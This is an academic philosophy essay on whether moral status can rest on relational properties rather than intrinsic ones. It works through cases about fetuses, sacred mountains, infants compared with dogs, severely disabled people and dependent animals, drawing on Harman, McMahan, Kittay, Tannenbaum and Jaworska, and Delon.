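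The fact that Sally's desire is not about her own life is not enough to explain why it doesn't count. Ellen, for example, spends her life raising money to relieve a famine in Africa, and some time after her death the relief effort succeeds, partly because of her. Harman thinks this success makes Ellen's life a better one. The famine was not otherwise part of Ellen's life, but her work extended her life to include the fate of the people she was helping. Sally could not extend her life to include Mark's fate in this way, even by stalking him and making a project of him. Harman suggests that people have a veto over projects that would make central parts of their lives part of someone else's. The famine victims welcome Ellen's project, or should, but Mark would not welcome Sally's.

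The veto needs limits. White South Africans who supported apartheid did not welcome the work of anti-apartheid campaigners abroad, but the end of apartheid was still good for those campaigners. After several such cases, Harman arrives at a rule for projects that concern central aspects of the life of an otherwise unconnected person:

- If that person *should not* reject the project, its success or failure affects the well-being of whoever pursues it.
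- If that person *should* reject the project, its success or failure does not affect the pursuer's well-being.
- If neither is true, it affects the pursuer's well-being unless the other person rejects the project, or would reject it on considering it.

Nina is free to reject the protesters' project and does, so her abortion is not bad for them. Where the hikers hike is not a central part of their lives, so they are not free to reject the tribe's project, and their hike is bad for the tribe.

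Harman considers two simpler explanations. The abortion might be bad for the protesters without giving Nina any reason against it, as a suitor's disappointment gives a woman no reason to marry him. Or the protesters' loss might give Nina a reason, but one that is silenced by her own needs, as a promise to meet one friend can silence the reason to stay chatting with another. Harman objects that in such cases one should still feel a little sorry for the person who loses out, and she thinks it is wrong, perhaps offensive, to say that Nina should feel sorry for the protesters.

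Harman's own rule has an odd consequence, though. Suppose a mountaineer has directed her whole life toward climbing Mountain X. If that means she may reject the tribe's project, her climb is not bad for the tribe at all, while a casual hiker's is. It seems more natural to say that both climbs are bad for the tribe but the mountaineer has a stronger reason to make hers. Harman could reply that the mountaineer should not reject the tribe's project, but then the rule depends on a prior judgment about what the tribe may ask of people. Harman also rejects a parallel rule for moral status, because what is at stake for other people is the wrong kind of consideration to decide whether a thing has that status. It isn't obvious why the same consideration should decide whether an event is bad for someone.

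These are problems for Harman's account of well-being, but they do not support the claim that worship confers status. Even if one of the simpler explanations is correct, the hikers' reason comes from the tribe's moral status, not the mountain's.

### What people judge about old, rare and sacred things

Ordinary people may give mountains more moral weight than Harman does. *The moral significance of protecting environmental and cultural objects* (Bastian, Crimston and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies on whether people think it wrong to destroy things that cannot feel. In the first, 98 participants rated how wrong it would be to destroy each of 22 items, on a scale from 1 to 7. The items were arranged in pairs, such as an old-growth forest and a new pine plantation, or a culturally sacred plot of land and a building plot. The average wrongness rating was 5.79 for the items that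 earlier participants had picked out as valuable for their own sake, and 3.64 for their counterparts. The difference was 1.87 standard deviations (d = 1.87), where 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

A third study, with 109 participants, repeated the result (d = 1.45). For items in the first group, how much value participants thought a thing had in its own right predicted how wrong they thought it was to destroy it, but its usefulness and economic value did not. In the fourth study, 108 participants rated 60 things, from waterfalls to train stations. Things rated higher for value in their own right were also rated more wrong to destroy (r = .76, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Wrongness also correlated with beauty (.69), sacredness (.65), age (.49) and rarity (.42). The fifth study was an experiment in which 412 participants each read one description of a forest, a cricket,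 a gemstone or a table. Participants thought destruction was more wrong when the description emphasised qualities such as beauty, rarity or age than when it emphasised usefulness and price (d = 0.56).

Bastian and colleagues conclude that people grant such objects "direct moral standing". This goes further than the ratings support, because participants rated how wrong it would be to destroy a thing, not whether the thing itself would be wronged. In the first study, the best predictor of these ratings was whether the destruction would matter to other people.

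The second study was meant to rule out concern for other people as an explanation. Its 102 participants imagined the last man on Earth destroying things before leaving for another planet, and they still thought it worse for him to destroy the items in the first group (4.64 against 3.06, d = 1.23). The pairing makes it hard to attribute the difference to a dislike of vandalism, since smashing a new table is as pointless as smashing an antique one. But if Harman is right that Ellen's life can go better after her death, the last man may still do something bad for the dead by destroying what they held sacred. And even if Diana's dress has value for its own sake, that is not enough to give it moral status.

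The findings count against the idea that people reserve moral concern for things with minds. They also suggest that people readily accept relational grounds for final value. The psychologists call rarity and sacredness "intrinsically valuable properties", but rarity is relational, and so is sacredness, since a perfect duplicate of a sacred book need not be sacred to anyone. No survey can show that a thing gains moral status when people ascribe that status to it. Even if every participant had loved Nina's fetus, the disagreement between Harman and her opponents would be unchanged. On a social-attribution view, however, a survey would measure part of what makes the thing matter.

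### A decision instead of a feeling

The protesters' only connection with Nina's fetus is their feelings about it. By contrast, Chambers (2020) argues in *It's Complicated* that a woman's decision to have a child can give her fetus claims on her even if it has no moral status of its own. One woman loves her fetus in the early weeks and grieves if she miscarries, while another at the same stage feels only distress at being pregnant. Chambers starts by assuming that both may be responding correctly, which means something must distinguish the two fetuses.

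She does not think the first woman's love distinguishes them. According to her Relational Principle, an early fetus has moral standing in relation to a person when it is that person's "productive end", meaning that she has undertaken to create a person and the fetus is the person she is creating. Love is an appropriate response to this relation but does not create it. Anyone who adopts an end commits herself to what achieving it requires, so a woman who intends to have the baby but drinks heavily acts wrongly whether or not the fetus survives.

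This gives a principled reason to treat a mother's attachment differently from a stranger's, because she is creating the child and the protesters, however much they care, are not. The same reason does not support giving status to Mountain X, because the tribe did not make it.

The standing Chambers describes is narrower than moral status as philosophers usually understand it, because it holds only in relation to those who are creating the child. The principle gives a passer-by no reason on the fetus's behalf to avoid knocking the woman down and causing a miscarriage, though he has strong reasons on hers. This limit is why Chambers presents her account as compatible with individualism about moral status. It is also hard to say for whose sake the woman should stop drinking. Chambers says the woman owes it to the person she is creating, who can have standing even before conception, but allows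 that if the fetus dies, the woman may have acted wrongfully without wronging anyone.

Harman (2000), in *Creation Ethics*, had already rejected a similar idea, that a fetus has moral status if and only if the pregnant woman plans to carry it to term. She imagines a woman who intends to have an abortion, is persuaded by a friend to continue the pregnancy, and a week later is persuaded to abort after all. The fetus would gain and then lose moral status without changing in any relevant way. This objection is less damaging to Chambers, because obligations that people take on by their own decisions do begin and end. But if the woman can end the obligation just by changing her mind, it gives the fetus little protection.

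### Two fetuses that are alike now

Harman has another explanation, independent of anyone's attitudes, of how one early fetus can be an appropriate object of love while another is not. In *Creation Ethics* she defended the *Actual Future Principle*, on which an early fetus that will become a person has some moral status and one that will die as an early fetus has none. *The Ever Conscious View and the Contingency of Moral Status* (Harman 2020) defends a broader version, the *Ever Conscious View*, on which a living being has moral status throughout its life if and only if it is conscious at some time in its life. If two healthy eight-week fetuses are alike in every detail, but one will grow up and the other will die in an abortion before it is ever conscious, then on this view only the first has moral status now.

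She argues for this from three claims that seem inconsistent: some early fetuses are appropriate objects of love, heavy smoking during a pregnancy is wrong because of what it does to the fetus, and an early abortion needs no moral justification. The first two imply that some early fetuses have moral status, and the third implies that some do not. A difference in the fetuses' futures would explain how all three claims can be true. In *Loving Someone Whose Death Wouldn't Matter*, Harman (2024) adds that the love in the first claim is the kind people have for persons, which includes concern for the other's well-being for the other's sake.

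The ground looks relational by the duplicate test, since the two fetuses are duplicates today but differ in status. Harman replies that the test should compare whole lives. If two beings have the same intrinsic properties throughout their lives, they have the same moral status, regardless of who loves them. Lovering objects that the two fetuses ultimately differ because nobody aborts the first, which is a fact about how others act on it. But this confuses a property with its cause. A woman's height depends on whether anyone fed her as a child, but it is still intrinsic to her. As Harman says, a pregnant woman's intentions can affect the fetus's moral status only by affecting what the fetus will later be like.

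Lovering's other objection is more fundamental. If a thing can have moral status now only because of a property it has now, the relevant property must be *being something that will be conscious*, and metaphysicians disagree about whether a property that refers to another time can be intrinsic. If no present property is needed, the fetus has its status either for no reason or because of its relation to something else, the conscious being it will become. Harman can deny that this being is something else, because she holds that the fetus and the later adult are one living organism at different ages. Someone who thinks that each of us is essentially a mind, which begins only when consciousness does, would say that the fetus and the conscious being are two things, and that the fetus has status because of its relation to the conscious being. So whether Harman's ground is relational depends partly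 on whether each of us was once a fetus.

The view also seems to let an abortion justify itself, because ending the fetus's life before it is conscious prevents it from having the moral status that would have counted against the abortion. Harman phrases the objection as "you just can't lose". If a woman aborts, the fetus turns out to be a kind that is acceptable to abort, and if she doesn't, it turns out to be a kind that is not. Harman accepts the first claim but denies the second. If a fetus that was carried to term had been aborted instead, it would have had no moral status, so aborting it would not have been wrong either.

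In the later paper, Harman supports this answer with a case unrelated to abortion. Alice has promised to have lunch with Betty, but learns that unless she sees a doctor at lunchtime she will create a child who will suffer horribly for several months and then die. She is right to break her promise. But she would miss the reason for breaking it if she listed the beings that have moral status and asked whether she would harm any of them, because the child never exists. Harman concludes that one should first ask whether an action would harm anything, and then whether that thing would have moral status *if one did the action*. On this test, an abortion harms the fetus, but the fetus has no moral status if the abortion takes place, so there is no reason against the abortion on the fetus's behalf. Killing an adult is different because an adult has already been conscious.

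Alice's case shows that people must consider beings who would have moral status if they acted, but not that they may ignore beings who would have it if they did *not* act. A method that counted both would give the right answer about Alice and still imply a reason against many early abortions. To rule that method out, Harman needs the claim that early abortion requires no justification, which is one of the three she started from. Lovering objects that she gives people who do not already accept those claims no reason to do so, and he seems to be right on this point.

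Chambers points out a different consequence of Harman's view. Suppose a woman who means to have the baby drinks heavily. If the fetus survives with injuries, she has harmed a being with moral status, but if the drinking kills it, it never had moral status. Harman can still blame the woman for the risk she took, since she expected the fetus to live. But Harman has to say that the drinking does the fetus no wrong if it kills the fetus, even though that is the worse outcome for it.

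Lovering proposes to explain Harman's three claims by a relational property, being an object of care. On his view, a fetus whose parents want it has moral status because they care about it, while an unwanted fetus has none. The wanted fetus's status is why its parents should love it and not harm it. He would give intrinsic grounds strict priority, so that a beloved teddy bear could never have a stronger moral status than an adult whom nobody loves. But the people shouting outside the clinic care very much about Nina's fetus, so it is an object of care too. Lovering can exclude their care by adopting Warren's limits on which attributions of moral status people must accept. He would then have to explain why Nina's rights prevent the fetus from gaining moral status, rather than only outweighing that status.

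## An infant and a dog with equal minds: status through kinship, species and upbringing

On Harman's Ever Conscious View, a newborn baby and a dog both have moral status because both are conscious. The view does not explain why most people think killing the baby is far worse. A grown dog may well have the more capable mind, since it can recognise its owners, remember where food is kept and obey a few commands. If moral status depended only on present mental capacities, neither the baby nor an adult with a severe and permanent cognitive disability would have higher status than a dog with a similar mind.

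Most people reject that conclusion. They hold what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the commonsense view, on which conscious human beings have full moral status however limited their minds, and most animals do not. A mental capacity that draws this line is hard to find. Requiring self-awareness or autonomy would exclude babies, while requiring only the capacity to feel pain would include dogs. A baby has the potential to become a reasoning adult, but Joel Feinberg pointed out that a potential American president has no claim to command the army. An appeal to potential also fails to cover a baby with a fatal disease or an adult with a permanent cognitive disability.

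In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) accepts that, under individualism, if it is permissible to kill an animal to save several people, it is also permissible to kill a human being whose capacities and potential are no greater, provided that nobody has a special tie to either. He had argued earlier, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), that the gap between how we treat the two should be closed mainly by treating animals better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* shows how wide this gap is in medical research. Scientists use large numbers of primates in painful and often lethal research, but may not enrol a cognitively disabled person in a risky study unless she is likely to benefit, even if she understands the study no better than a chimpanzee would.

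Defenders of relational views try to keep the commonsense view by finding a relation that the baby and the disabled adult have but the dog lacks.

### Membership of a species that reasons

One proposed relational ground is being human, since species membership usually depends on descent or on which creatures one could breed with. But if there were Martians as clever as human beings, it would be arbitrary to give full moral status to a human being with a severe cognitive disability and withhold it from a Martian with the same disability. Defenders therefore usually appeal to membership of *any* species whose normal members have sophisticated minds. Carl Cohen, who used the argument to defend experiments on animals, wrote that disability does not eject anyone from the moral community, because "the issue is one of kind".

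It is not obvious why an individual should gain a status from abilities that only others have. The human species matters morally because its typical members can reason and care about things, but a baby belongs to it because of her parents or her genes. McMahan tests the inference from species to individual with a case in which it counts against someone. Suppose the doctrine of original sin is true, and human beings deserve Hell unless Jesus saves them. For no known reason, God has created one woman without the sin, and she has never heard of Jesus. If individuals should be treated according to the nature of their kind, she deserves Hell too. McMahan expects most people to think that a just God would judge her by her own nature. Defenders of the inference could reply that a kind can raise its members' status but never lower it, but they would have to explain why.

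*The Ethics of Killing* contains a better-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Suppose scientists enhance some chimpanzees until they have sophisticated minds. While these Superchimps are few, the norm for the species is still an ordinary chimp's mind. Once they outnumber the others, the norm changes, and every ordinary chimp belongs to a cognitively sophisticated species. If moral status depended on that norm, an ordinary chimp that had never met a Superchimp would gain full moral status without changing itself. If disease later killed most of the Superchimps, the ordinary chimp would presumably lose that status again.

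Defenders can reply that a species norm does not depend on how many members meet it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they take the norm to be what is *characteristic* of a species, so the human norm would stay the same even if most human beings ceased to be self-conscious. On this view, a laboratory could not raise the status of chimps by producing large numbers of Superchimps.

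This answers McMahan's original example, but not a variant in which the Superchimps interbreed and become a separate species. One of their young is so severely impaired that its mind is just like an ordinary chimp's. On the species view, the impaired Superchimp has full moral status and the ordinary chimp does not, though they differ only in classification. Numbers play no part in this version. A defender has to say that classification itself matters morally, which is the claim that needed explaining.

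Species membership still has supporters in law. *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach* (2026) argues that animals should receive legal rights based on their species rather than their individual capacities, and objects that theories based on sentience leave some human beings unprotected. A court may have good reason to prefer a category it can apply without testing anyone's mind, but that would not make the category the ground of anyone's moral status.

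### Fellow members and the Martian

Robert Nozick, and possibly T. M. Scanlon, appeal to fellowship within a species. People owe more to relatives than to strangers, and perhaps human beings similarly owe more to one another than to other animals. On this view, the baby has a claim on other human beings because she is one of them, not because of what typical adults can do.

Scanlon writes that being "of human born" is a strong reason to give a being the same status as other humans. He thinks morality consists of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A baby cannot reject anything, so he asks what she could reasonably reject if she understood the question, and imagines a trustee who objects for her. Since he leaves open whether animals could have trustees too, the tie of birth has to explain why the baby's claims are stronger than the dog's.

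McMahan accepts that some relations, such as parenthood, give people moral reasons, but he holds that these reasons are *agent-relative*, applying only to those in the relation, whereas moral status gives reasons to everyone. Suppose a Martian comes across a human baby. If the baby's higher status rests on fellowship among human beings, the Martian has no more reason to spare her for her own sake than to spare a dog with a similar mind. He may have to consider her parents, but only as a visitor has to consider the owners of a pet. The relation therefore does not give her moral status in the ordinary sense, however much it obliges human beings to do for her.

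The objection does not apply to the appeal to species norms, because if belonging to a reasoning species confers status, a Martian can recognise that as well as a human can. So a defender of the commonsense view must choose between a ground that binds everyone but seems arbitrary and one that is easier to understand but binds only human beings.

Some defenders of fellowship might accept the limit, since there are no Martians here to take advantage of it, and any who came would still have to respect human attachments. McMahan doubts that fellowship gives even human beings much of a reason. Being someone's parent plainly matters, unlike shared membership of the animal kingdom. He thinks sharing a species is most like sharing a race, another purely biological relation, and one that liberals regard as a pernicious basis for loyalty. In *The Ethics of Killing* he adds that species is not a source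 of identity in the way a nation is, because nobody's sense of who he is depends on being human rather than a rabbit.

Bernard Williams suggested that human beings may lack that feeling because they have never had to deal with another creature that could answer back. If one arrived, they might become very conscious of their common history. This seems plausible as psychology. But nations also become conscious of what they share when they meet a rival, and the feeling does not show that foreigners count for less.

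### Some mother's child

The American philosopher Eva Feder Kittay appeals to a closer relation, holding that being someone's child is sufficient for full moral status. She regards this relation as social as well as biological. Parents need nurses, teachers and neighbours to help bring up a child, and somebody to take over if they die. According to Kittay, they can do right by their child only if the wider society also recognises the child's worth. Many people besides the parents would then have obligations because of this relation.

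This answers the impartiality objection, but the demands also have to be for the daughter's sake. A neighbour who feeds the girl only because her mother is relying on him is doing the mother a favour. Kittay can answer that the mother needs him to care about the girl herself, and that he misunderstands the request if he looks after her daughter only as he would someone else's property. Even so, the argument has the same gap as Warren's claim that respect for people extends to what they revere. It gives the neighbour a strong reason to treat the girl as having moral status, but it doesn't show that her mother's need gives her that status. Nicolas Delon argues more directly that a relational ground can give reasons to outsiders.

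The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a weaker claim than Kittay's, Bonnie Steinbock's view that being someone's child only enhances a moral status that a being already has. Consciousness might give a dog and a baby weak rights to aid and protection, but the baby's rights would reach full strength because she is also the child of a moral agent, while the dog's parents are not moral agents.

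Steinbock's version requires consciousness as well as parentage, so it avoids a consequence of the species view that some people find hard to believe. The species view gives full moral status to a baby with anencephaly, who is born without the higher brain and cannot be conscious, because she is human. But Steinbock's version still faces the difficulty about the Martian, who might reasonably ask why somebody else's parenthood should strengthen his own reasons.

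Kittay also says that belonging to the human species matters because people share a form of life, including activities, hopes, fears and ways of knowing one another. McMahan objects that the most severely impaired human beings cannot share most of these things, and that if a minimal part in human life is enough, some dogs take a larger one. He quotes the philosopher George Pitcher, who called Lupa and Remus, the two dogs he and his partner took in, "our surrogate children" and wrote that he cared for their welfare as strongly as a devoted father would.

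In response, Kittay doubts that human beings of the kind McMahan describes exist. She argues that nobody can be certain that a particular human being has only the cognitive capacities of an animal. McMahan replies that brains develop gradually. Some babies have brains that cannot support consciousness, and most people's brains support far more than a chimpanzee's does, so it would be surprising if nobody's development had stopped in between.

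He is probably right that such people exist, but Kittay is right that they are very hard to identify. Relatives and professionals who spend a long time with someone who at first seemed unresponsive often report gradually learning to recognize her moods and wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests presuming that every human being has full moral status, partly because wrongly denying someone that status would be terrible, and partly because people treated as able to respond may become better at responding. This is a sound policy but an uncomfortable theory of status, because with perfect tests it would permit excluding some people and imply that excluding them was progress.

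Kittay also replies that no argument should persuade anyone that dangerous and useless experiments on a disabled person who cannot consent are acceptable. One can reasonably be more certain of this than of any premise in moral philosophy. But this conviction alone does not show what grounds the disabled person's status, and an individualist who wants to protect animals from such experiments can share it.

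Stephen Mulhall, a British philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein, denies that anyone needs to identify a ground for moral status. He holds that seeing someone as a human being already means seeing a fellow creature with a claim on us, and that a person whom disability excludes from much of human life has suffered a misfortune that might have been ours. McMahan finds several possible meanings in this, one of which is that disabled people share in human life simply because human practice includes recognising them as fellow creatures.

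That would be a social-attribution view, which McMahan rejects by pointing out that societies until recently shut many severely disabled people away in dismal institutions and ignored them. If recognition confers status, these people had a lower status then than they would have now, and the neglect wronged them less. McMahan calls this conclusion "plainly unacceptable". Mulhall could reply that he did not mean the concept of a human being to depend on whatever a society happens to do, since people can criticise one of their practices by appealing to others. But then something other than the practice of recognition has to explain why the people in those institutions had a claim to better treatment even then.

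### Anderson's rats

In a 2004 essay, Elizabeth Anderson bases rights on both a capacity and membership of a community. She thinks a being can have rights against moral agents only if it can take part in *reciprocal accommodation* with them, which roughly means that each side can adjust to the other. A rat in a kitchen wall cannot live with the family on terms that suit both, so it has no right against them not to be killed. It might still be capable of accommodation with someone who loves rats, and could then gain rights against that person if it met further conditions.

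The capacity is necessary for rights but not sufficient. Anderson thinks a being that also belongs to human society, as nonhumans can, has rights to aid and to be left unharmed, though perhaps weaker ones than those that come with full moral status. A pet dog seems to qualify easily. A newborn baby belongs to human society at least as much as a dog does, but for the first few weeks her family does nearly all the accommodating. The theory therefore reasonably explains why people owe more to a pet than to a rat in the wall, but it does not place the baby above the dog. It also makes rights depend on who is dealing with whom, so McMahan's Martian raises the same problem as before.

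Anderson also mentions an interest in being dignified in the eyes of the human community. This interest may call for treating a disabled person differently from a dog with a similar mind. For instance, leaving a severely disabled man naked in a hospital corridor degrades him, whether or not he understands why, while a dog needs no clothes. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Anderson does not show how an interest in dignity leads to a strong right not to be killed.

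### Learning by doing

In *Person-Rearing Relationships as a Key to Higher Moral Status*, Tannenbaum and Jaworska (2014) try to explain the difference in moral status between the baby and the dog by a capacity the baby already has. They assume that sophisticated cognitive capacities raise a being's moral status, and argue that a being can have such a capacity in an incomplete form, which also raises its status.

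The argument starts from the way people learn. A beginner at the piano reads a few notes and slowly presses the keys. Because she is trying to master the instrument, pressing the keys is an *incomplete realization* of playing the piano, not just bad playing. A cat that walked over the same keys in the same order would not be playing the piano, even incompletely.

Unlike a beginner at the piano, a baby does not know what she is trying to learn, but Tannenbaum and Jaworska think another person can supply the goal. When a father smiles, waits for his daughter to smile and then smiles again, he is helping her become someone who can reason and follow rules. She copies him without knowing this, but his goal guides what they do together. Her part in the game is an incomplete realization of following a rule, and so of practical reasoning.

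A mentor cannot transform an activity just by wishing. Tannenbaum and Jaworska set two conditions:

- It must be reasonable for the mentor to adopt the goal.
- What the learner does must be a feasible means of achieving it.

A man who hopes to teach his goldfish chess fails both, so the goldfish is only swimming.

A baby's moral status is higher because of her *capacity* to take part in activities of this sort, not because she is doing so at a given moment. She therefore keeps that status when she falls asleep or her father leaves the room. Tannenbaum and Jaworska hold that this capacity has the same type of value as an adult's capacity to reason. A healthy baby easily meets both conditions. Her parents can reasonably hope that she will grow up to think for herself, and their games with her are part of how she will learn to.

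An adult with a permanent and severe disability is a harder case, because nobody can reasonably expect her to achieve cognitive sophistication. For this case, Tannenbaum and Jaworska distinguish two ways of having a goal. A person may try to bring the goal about, which makes it an *aim*, or use it to choose the next best aim, which makes it a *standard*. A physiotherapist whose patient will never walk may still be guided by what walking involves when she decides to work on his balance.

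The disabled woman's carer, because of her role, must have the woman's flourishing as a goal. Tannenbaum and Jaworska think that human flourishing includes developing a sophisticated mind, so the carer can reasonably hold that as a standard. She might then aim for the woman to recognise a routine or choose between two drinks. The woman's activities are a feasible means to those aims, which makes them incomplete realizations of more sophisticated activities.

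The dog fails for a different reason, which is that it can flourish completely without ever reasoning about rules, so its owner has no cause to treat a reasoning mind as the standard for its life. In unusual circumstances someone might reasonably aim to make a dog think like a person, but nothing the dog did would be a feasible means to that end. So a dog can play the same smiling game with its owner, perhaps even better than the baby does, without incompletely realizing practical reasoning.

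Like most theories of this kind, the account leaves some people out. In a later paper, Tannenbaum and Jaworska say it does not cover humans who have some rudimentary conscious activity but cannot copy a sophisticated activity in any form. These include children and adults with the most profound impairments, for whom Kittay would most want an argument.

### Whether the ground is intrinsic

If the baby's status depended on having a mentor, it would be relational, and an abandoned baby would lack it. Tannenbaum and Jaworska deny that an actual relationship is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the baby's capacity to the capacity to play a squash match. A woman needs an opponent to play, but she still has the capacity when she goes home alone. The baby's capacity likewise belongs to her, so a Martian who finds her has the same reason to spare her as her neighbours do.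 Thaddeus Metz similarly bases moral status on a capacity for communal relationships.

For a healthy baby, the duplicate test mostly supports this. If someone took in an exact copy of her that had no parents, the copy would learn to return smiles as quickly as the original, and its mentor could reasonably expect it to learn to reason as it grew up.

Still, some capacities depend on a thing's surroundings. A key that can open a certain front door can no longer do so once the owner changes the lock, though the key itself hasn't changed. The disabled woman's capacity may be more like the key's, because it depends on whether a carer could reasonably hold cognitive sophistication as a standard for her. That depends on what counts as flourishing for her. According to Timmerman and Fischer (2019), in *The Problem with Person-Rearing Accounts of Moral Status*, Tannenbaum and Jaworska leave two answers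 open.

One answer is that an individual flourishes by having what is good for normal members of her species. On this answer, if an exact duplicate of the disabled woman belonged to a species in which everyone had a mind like hers, the duplicate would already be flourishing. Her carers would have no reason to hold a more sophisticated mind as a standard, and she would have a lower moral status than the woman. The difference in status would rest entirely on what is normal in each one's species, so the ground of the disabled woman's status would be relational.

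Timmerman and Fischer show how strange the result is with an imaginary girl called Anomaly. Her parents are human and she looks human, but a large mutation has made her the first member of a new species that could not interbreed with ours. Her mind will never develop beyond that of an average two-year-old. Since this is normal for her species, the account seems to give her a lower status than a human girl whose disability leaves her with the same abilities. Classifying Anomaly as human because of her appearance would let appearance decide who matters, which few people want. Classifying her by her parents would mean that a puppy was human too if a woman somehow gave birth to it.

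Perhaps the infant's parents should raise her as a thinking person anyway, because she is their daughter. But Timmerman and Fischer object that if outside obligations can make this goal reasonable, someone might acquire the same obligation toward a dog, for instance by promising a dying and deluded relative to raise it as a person. The feasibility condition excludes a dog whose owner *aims* to give it a reasoning mind, but it may not exclude one whose owner treats a reasoning mind only as a standard and settles for the next best aim that the dog can achieve.

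The other answer is that flourishing depends on an individual's own *intrinsic potential*, which her genes determine. It measures her life by the highest capacities she has ever had or had the potential to have. This avoids any appeal to what other members of the species are like, but it can unexpectedly give different statuses to disabled people with the same abilities. Timmerman and Fischer describe two girls with the same severe disability. Hadit had the genetic potential for a typical human mind, but something went wrong in her development. Neverdid has a genetic condition and never had that potential. On this view, only Hadit has the higher status.

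They also doubt that a lost potential should matter. Suppose a scientist edits a puppy's genes so that it could grow up to reason, and reverses the edit an hour later. The puppy grows into an ordinary dog. It seems absurd that an hour of potential should give it a higher status than other dogs for life, but it is unclear how Tannenbaum and Jaworska can deny the puppy that status while counting Hadit's lost potential in her favour. Lost potential is also not intrinsic by the ordinary test, since an exact duplicate of Hadit made today would have no such past. Comparing whole lives, as Harman does, would make it intrinsic again but would not make the puppy's case any less odd.

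The account explains well how a healthy baby can differ from a dog, and the ground it gives seems to be the baby's own. It is much less secure for adults with permanent disabilities, and in the abstract of the 2014 paper Tannenbaum and Jaworska say only that they "attempt to extend" it to people with severe cognitive impairments. The species-norm answer makes species morally important again, and the intrinsic-potential answer leaves out some of the people the account was meant to include.

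Even where the account succeeds, it does not establish *full* moral status. Tannenbaum and Jaworska assume that a completely realized capacity to reason is enough for that status, and argue that an incompletely realized one has the same type of value. But two things can have the same type of value in different amounts, as a beginner's piano playing and a professional's do. Their argument supports giving the baby a higher status than the dog, but it does not show how much higher, or that the presumption against killing her to save several others is as strong as it is for an adult. Someone might use Steinbock's proposal to make up the difference, since the baby is also somebody's child. That part of her status would be relational, though, and it would again be unclear why a Martian would have to respect it.

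## A dependent animal and its wild duplicate: vulnerability as a ground

A Martian might find it easier to respect a relation that affects how easily a creature is harmed. Imagine two goats that are exact duplicates. A farmer bred the first and keeps it in a bare paddock, where it eats only what he brings. The second lives on a mountainside, finds its own food and has never met a human. If the farmer goes away for a month and leaves nobody to feed his goat, he wrongs it. Hardly anyone would say that he also wrongs the goat on the mountain, yet the two animals can suffer equally. Either the first goat has a moral status that the second lacks, or they have the same status and people owe them different things.

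The goats have to be imaginary because breeding changes animals. An unshorn farm sheep keeps growing wool until it struggles to walk, wherever it lives, so part of its dependence on people is in its own body. Duplicate goats have no such bodily differences, so they differ only in their surroundings and history.

### From final value to moral status

In *Moral Status, Final Value, and Extrinsic Properties*, the philosopher Nicolas Delon (2014) argues that such a difference can be a difference in moral status.

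1. Whatever has moral status has final value.
2. A thing's moral status depends on the properties that its final value rests on.
3. Some final value rests on relational properties.
4. Some things with final value of that kind have moral status.
5. So the moral status of some things depends partly on their relational properties.

The first premise comes from what it means to owe something to a being. A man who feeds a pig because he owes it to the pig acts for the pig's sake, not for its meat or merely to contribute to something larger, such as the survival of a rare breed. Delon takes these features to be marks of final value, which is value that does not derive from the value of something else or consist in being part of a valuable whole.

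He supports the second premise by arguing that value and obligation rest on the same features. A thing's value calls for attitudes such as respect or care, and people often express these attitudes by doing what they are obliged to do. For example, a pig is valuable for its own sake because it is sentient and has a rich emotional and social life, and anyone would cite the same facts to explain why it is wrong to kick a pig.

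The examples of Princess Diana's dress and the untouched wilderness were supposed to establish the third premise. To show how the fourth might be true, *Against Moral Intrinsicalism* (Delon, 2015) gives the example of Delon's own cat, which he values in a distinctive way partly because he rescued it and it depends on him.

The second premise is the weak point. One of the last rhinoceroses of its kind has moral status because it can suffer, and it may have additional final value because it is rare. But a poacher who shoots it does not seem to wrong it more than he would wrong a common rhinoceros. Its rarity gives people another reason to protect it, but apparently not one that concerns the animal's own sake. If the premise means that *every* basis of a thing's final value is also a basis of its status, the rhinoceros is a counterexample. If it means only that at least one basis of a thing's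 final value is also a basis of its status, the rhinoceros's sentience satisfies it, but the conclusion does not follow.

Delon's own claim is more cautious than the numbered argument. He says that beings with both moral status and relational final value "very likely" have a status that is partly relational, and in the later essay he acknowledges that he still has to show that the status and the value depend on the same properties. To show this, he needs a relation that matters to the being itself, unlike rarity, which does not matter to the rhinoceros.

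### Why a painting has no status

Delon looks for this relation only among beings that have a welfare, meaning that things can go better or worse for them. He borrows a contrast from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A painting may count in its own right, so that people ought to preserve it even if nobody will ever see it again, but people cannot act for its *sake*, as they can for a bird's. Someone who slashed the *Mona Lisa* would damage it without making anything worse for it, and so would not wrong it, just as an attendant who burned Diana's dress would not wrong the dress.

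The requirement also fits Harman's account of moral status, which Delon uses. On that account, a thing has moral status if there is a reason not to harm it simply because the harm is bad for it. This rules out anything that cannot be harmed, but it allows relations as well as intrinsic properties to affect what is bad for a being. Keeping a pig alone is bad for it because pigs are social. Delon thinks that other people's expectations and attitudes can similarly affect how badly a being fares.

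So he gives relations a smaller role than Kittay or Anderson does. A being enters the moral community by having a welfare, and its relations can then affect what its status includes. In *Agential value* (2023), Delon still held that all and only beings with a welfare have moral status, but he had come to think that a being could have a welfare without feeling anything, if it had aims of its own that could succeed or fail. That would let in some robots and AI systems, but not the dress or the mountain.

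### A fragile vase and an undefended city

The relation Delon relies on most is vulnerability, which he defines as a disposition that makes a being more likely to be harmed than comparable duplicates in other surroundings. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and the standard example is fragility. A vase is fragile because of its material and thickness. It stays fragile in a padded box, and any perfect duplicate is just as fragile.

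Many philosophers think that all dispositions are intrinsic in this way. In *An Extrinsic Dispositional Account of Vulnerability*, Armstrong (2017) recounts a counterexample from Jennifer McKitrick. A defence system outside a city's limits protects the city from every attack. If somebody switches the system off, the city becomes vulnerable although nothing inside it has changed. Likewise, a person is less vulnerable walking with bodyguards than walking alone. Delon follows McKitrick and concludes that vulnerability, unlike fragility, is relational.

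Martin, Tavaglione and Hurst (2014), in *Resolving the conflict*, classify vulnerability differently. They hold that every being with certain kinds of interests is vulnerable, and that circumstances only affect how likely this vulnerability is to show itself. The two goats are therefore equally vulnerable, just as two identical glasses are equally fragile when one is in a box and the other is at the edge of a table. Armstrong objects that this use of the word is too broad. Patients have an interest in speaking to doctors in their own language, but in a town where everybody speaks the same language, it would be odd to call them vulnerable to being addressed in another.

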